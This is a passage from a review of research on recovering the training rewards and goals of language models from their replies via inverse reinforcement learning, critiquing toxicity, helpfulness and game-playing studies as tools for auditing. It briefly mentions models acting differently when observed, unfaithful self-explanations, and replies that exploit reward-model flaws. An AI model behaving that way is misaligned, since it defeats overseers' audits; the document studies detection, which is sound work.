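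An observer who infers "be correct" has found the training reward and can predict both models' replies to similar prompts. But the observer is wrong about the second model's goal, and the mistake shows only when a user is wrong. *Causal methods for LLM development and evaluation* (2026) makes the same point about rewards that agree in training but diverge in new conditions. It proposes finding all the rewards that fit the behaviour, which could bound the probability of harmful actions.

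Goals are also hard to infer when the observer doesn't know what the agent believes. If an agent wants a key that is in the right-hand room but believes it is in the left-hand one, it will go left, and an observer who knows where the key is may conclude that the agent doesn't want it. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) cites a proof by Bellot and colleagues that such gaps between an agent's internal model and its environment limit what behaviour can reveal about goals. It also expresses doubt that the usual IRL assumptions about how agents choose hold for agents built on language models. If an agent changes its behaviour because it is being observed, both a learned reward function and a direct description of its behaviour can be misleading.

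### Models trained to avoid toxic text

In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) trained two small open Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to avoid toxic language. The reward came from a toxicity classifier. For the IRL step, they added a single trainable layer to a frozen copy of the language model and adjusted that layer until non-toxic texts scored well above toxic ones.

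The texts came from 2,000 online comments that people had labelled toxic or non-toxic, with 1,500 for training and 500 for testing. Joselowitz and colleagues say they wanted to learn from "perfect demonstrations", and in the main experiment they seem to have used the labelled comments in place of the trained model's replies. If so, the experiment shows that one layer can learn to classify toxicity from labelled examples, which is much easier than inferring a reward from what a model wrote.

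They report that the recovered rewards classified 84% of comments correctly for the smaller model and 89% for the larger. Their breakdown of errors on the test comments implies 75% and 85%, perhaps because it uses a different cut-off. More importantly, these figures measure agreement with human labels rather than with the training reward. The larger model's recovered reward agreed with the training reward on only 72% of test comments, and labelling every comment non-toxic would have achieved 64%. Some of the disagreement may come from the cut-off, since the recovered reward classified about 300 of the 500 comments as toxic and the training reward about 180.

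Joselowitz and colleagues treat it as a success that the recovered rewards were more accurate than the training reward. That would be useful to someone building a toxicity filter, but it should concern someone auditing a model, because a faithful copy of the training reward would make the same mistakes as the original.

They also used the recovered rewards to train new models. For the smaller model, the estimated probability of toxic output on a set of difficult prompts fell from 12.4% to 6.2%, compared with 6.7% under the original reward. For the larger model, it fell from 23.7% to 22.3%, compared with 22.2% under the original reward. The close match for the larger model is weak evidence because the original reward had hardly changed that model's behaviour.

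IRL produced a different reward after each of 60 rounds of training. Several of these classified comments equally well but gave them very different scores. Joselowitz and colleagues regard this ambiguity as a strength, suggesting that the different rewards reflect the variety of human preferences. This seems wrong. All 60 came from successive rounds of one training process on the same labels, so the differences between them come from the fitting rather than from differences in what people prefer.

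#### A distribution over rewards

Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, treat the ambiguity as something to measure. They used seven open models with between 70 million and 8 billion parameters, and collected a reply of about 20 tokens to each prompt from the model before and after training. They represent a reply o by a list of numbers φ(o) taken from the language model itself, and assume that the reward is a weighted sum θ·φ(o). The probability that the trained model's reply o⁺ ranks above the original model's reply o⁻ is then

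P(o⁺ above o⁻) = σ( αθ·[φ(o⁺) − φ(o⁻)] ), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

and Bayes' rule gives a distribution over the weights θ. This likelihood is known as the Bradley–Terry model.

For toxicity, the average reward from this distribution identified the trained model's reply in 75% of pairs for a 1-billion-parameter model and 77% for an 8-billion-parameter one. For helpfulness, it did so in about 73% of pairs for both. When used to score single texts, the larger model's reward ranked a non-toxic text above a toxic one 92% of the time.

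The accuracy on pairs may not come entirely from differences in toxicity. Before training, the smaller models gave toxic replies to only 12% to 26% of a set of high-risk prompts, so unless the researchers selected their pairs, most pairs contained no toxic reply. A reward that could only tell toxic from non-toxic replies would do no better than chance on those pairs, and would be right 56% to 63% of the time overall. The inferred reward must therefore reflect finer degrees of toxicity or other differences between the two models, such as style. Both help to predict behaviour, but the training reward may not depend on style.

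Bou and colleagues then update the distribution in five rounds, each with new pairs, which narrows it. They measure its size by the logarithm of the determinant of its covariance matrix, which was −196 after a single round and −897 after five. If there is one weight for each of the 2,048 numbers in this model's internal representation of a token, the variance of a typical weight fell by about 29%. Accuracy on pairs was 76.0% with a single round and 75.2% with five.

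A narrower distribution is not necessarily closer to the truth. Exact Bayesian inference gives the same answer whether the data arrive in one batch or five, so the narrowing reflects either more data or the approximations in the method. The distribution also covers only rewards that are weighted sums of the chosen features. If the training reward is not one of them, the distribution will narrow around the wrong reward.

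The best evidence for the method comes from training new models on the inferred reward, because models tend to exploit flaws in the reward they are trained on. With the reward from the first round, the new model avoided toxic words by writing meaningless fragments. With rewards from later rounds, it wrote fluently and became less toxic at about the same rate as under the true reward. The later rewards can therefore substitute for the true reward on this task, though they may not be the same function.

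### When better predictions mean a worse copy

Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Failures*, measured the distance to the training reward directly. They gave extra weight to "failures", the pairs that the reward ranked wrongly or nearly tied. They identified failures from toxicity labels in one version, and from small or negative gaps between the two scores in another. Their distance measure is a form of STARC for single replies, and ranges from 0 for identical rewards to 2 for opposite ones. These results are for the larger Pythia model.

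| Method | Chance of ranking the two kinds of text correctly | Distance from training reward |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum-entropy IRL | 0.885 | 0.709 |
| Extra weight on failures found from labels | 0.909 | 0.628 |
| Extra weight on failures found from score gaps | 0.922 | 0.822 |

The last method gave the best classifier but the least accurate copy of the training reward. Patel and colleagues write that it had the smallest distance, but their table contradicts this. A likely reason for the mixed result is that the method pushes apart the scores of replies it had scored almost equally. This makes classification easier, but it makes the copy less accurate if the training reward also scored those replies almost equally.

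The result also undermines a theoretical claim in the same work. Patel and colleagues prove that stricter constraints on failures leave fewer rewards that fit, and infer that the distance to the true reward cannot grow. But the constraints may exclude the true reward, and then the remaining rewards can be similar to each other and still be wrong.

Beigi and colleagues obtained closer copies with a more flexible method. They trained a language model with 7 billion parameters on five reward models in turn. They then trained a neural network to pick out the trained model's reply from a group with four replies by the original model. The network's scores had rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.89 with the training rewards. (The paper's introduction gives 0.89 as the minimum, but in the results it is the maximum.) This is the strongest evidence so far that much of a training reward can be recovered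 from replies alone.

Beigi and colleagues also compared ways of reproducing the trained model's behaviour. GPT-4 judged replies from each new model against replies from the one being copied, so a perfect copy would win 50% of the time. The model trained on the inferred reward won 48.1% of the time, and the one trained to imitate the replies won 38.5%. Direct preference optimisation, which trains on the pairs without a separate reward, produced a model that won 49.6%. An explicit reward is therefore not necessary for reproducing behaviour. Beigi and colleagues want one because they can split it into parts and inspect them, and they say that it need not be the exact training reward.

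### Choices and games

Other researchers describe a model by its choices without inferring a training reward. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues test whether a model's stated preferences fit a single utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. Suppose a language model prefers A to B 73% of the time and B to C 73% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, utilities of 2, 1 and 0 fit these choices and predict that the language model will prefer A to C 88% of the time. If it usually prefers C to A, no utilities fit well.

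Mazeika and colleagues report that language models' preferences become more coherent as the models become more capable. They ask whether models only repeat opinions or have values that shape their decisions. Coherence is some evidence for values, but a model that repeated a consistent set of opinions from its training text would also give coherent answers. Utilities that fit a model's answers well summarise those answers. Testing whether they are also the model's goals would require giving it a chance to bring about the outcomes its answers favour, when doing so would worsen its performance on another task.

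*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) studies how models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic play the repeated prisoner's dilemma in tournaments against standard strategies such as tit-for-tat. It reports that the models have persistent "strategic fingerprints". Google's Gemini models exploited cooperative opponents and retaliated against defectors, while OpenAI's models kept cooperating even in hostile tournaments, with disastrous results for them.

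These fingerprints describe policies, and different motives could produce the same policy. OpenAI's models may have valued cooperation for its own sake, or they may have wanted points and misjudged their opponents. Payne and Alloui-Cros also analysed nearly 32,000 explanations that the models wrote for their moves, and argue that this reasoning affected the decisions. The explanations could help to distinguish a preference from a misjudgement, which a record of moves cannot do by itself. But a model's account of its reasoning may be wrong, so the explanations need to be checked against the model's moves under changed conditions, such as a different payoff for mutual cooperation.

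### Has anyone compared rewards with behaviour?

None of these studies compares a learned reward with a behavioural representation on the same strategy labels. No such comparison for language models appears to have been published, though two experiments come close.

Bou and colleagues inserted irrelevant keywords into some prompts and tried to detect which replies came from the altered prompts. The toxicity classifier scored 0.55 to 0.58, where 0.5 is chance, while the average inferred reward scored 0.63 to 0.70 and the uncertainty about the reward scored 0.86 to 0.88. They present this as an advantage of auditing objectives over auditing outputs. However, the classifier was built to detect toxicity, so there was no reason to expect it to react to the keywords. The uncertainty also correlated at 0.989 with a simple measure of how unusual a text's features were compared with the training texts.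 That measure describes behaviour directly and would probably have worked about as well.

Beigi and colleagues tried to detect replies that earned high scores from a reward model by exploiting its flaws, for example by being long. Parts of the reward they inferred scored 0.86 to 0.91 at detecting these replies, compared with 0.58 to 0.79 for simple rules and for the flawed reward model's own score. But they chose those parts using labelled examples of such replies, usually 100 to 500. A fair comparison would be with an ordinary text classifier trained on the same examples.

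Their five reward models would also provide labels for a proper test. An experimenter could train several language models on each reward model, infer a reward from each language model's replies, and train a classifier to identify the original reward model from the inferred reward. The behavioural baseline would be a classifier that instead uses the average features of the trained model's replies minus those of the original model's replies to the same prompts. As with traders and homes, both classifiers would have to be tested on whole training runs that were not used to fit them.
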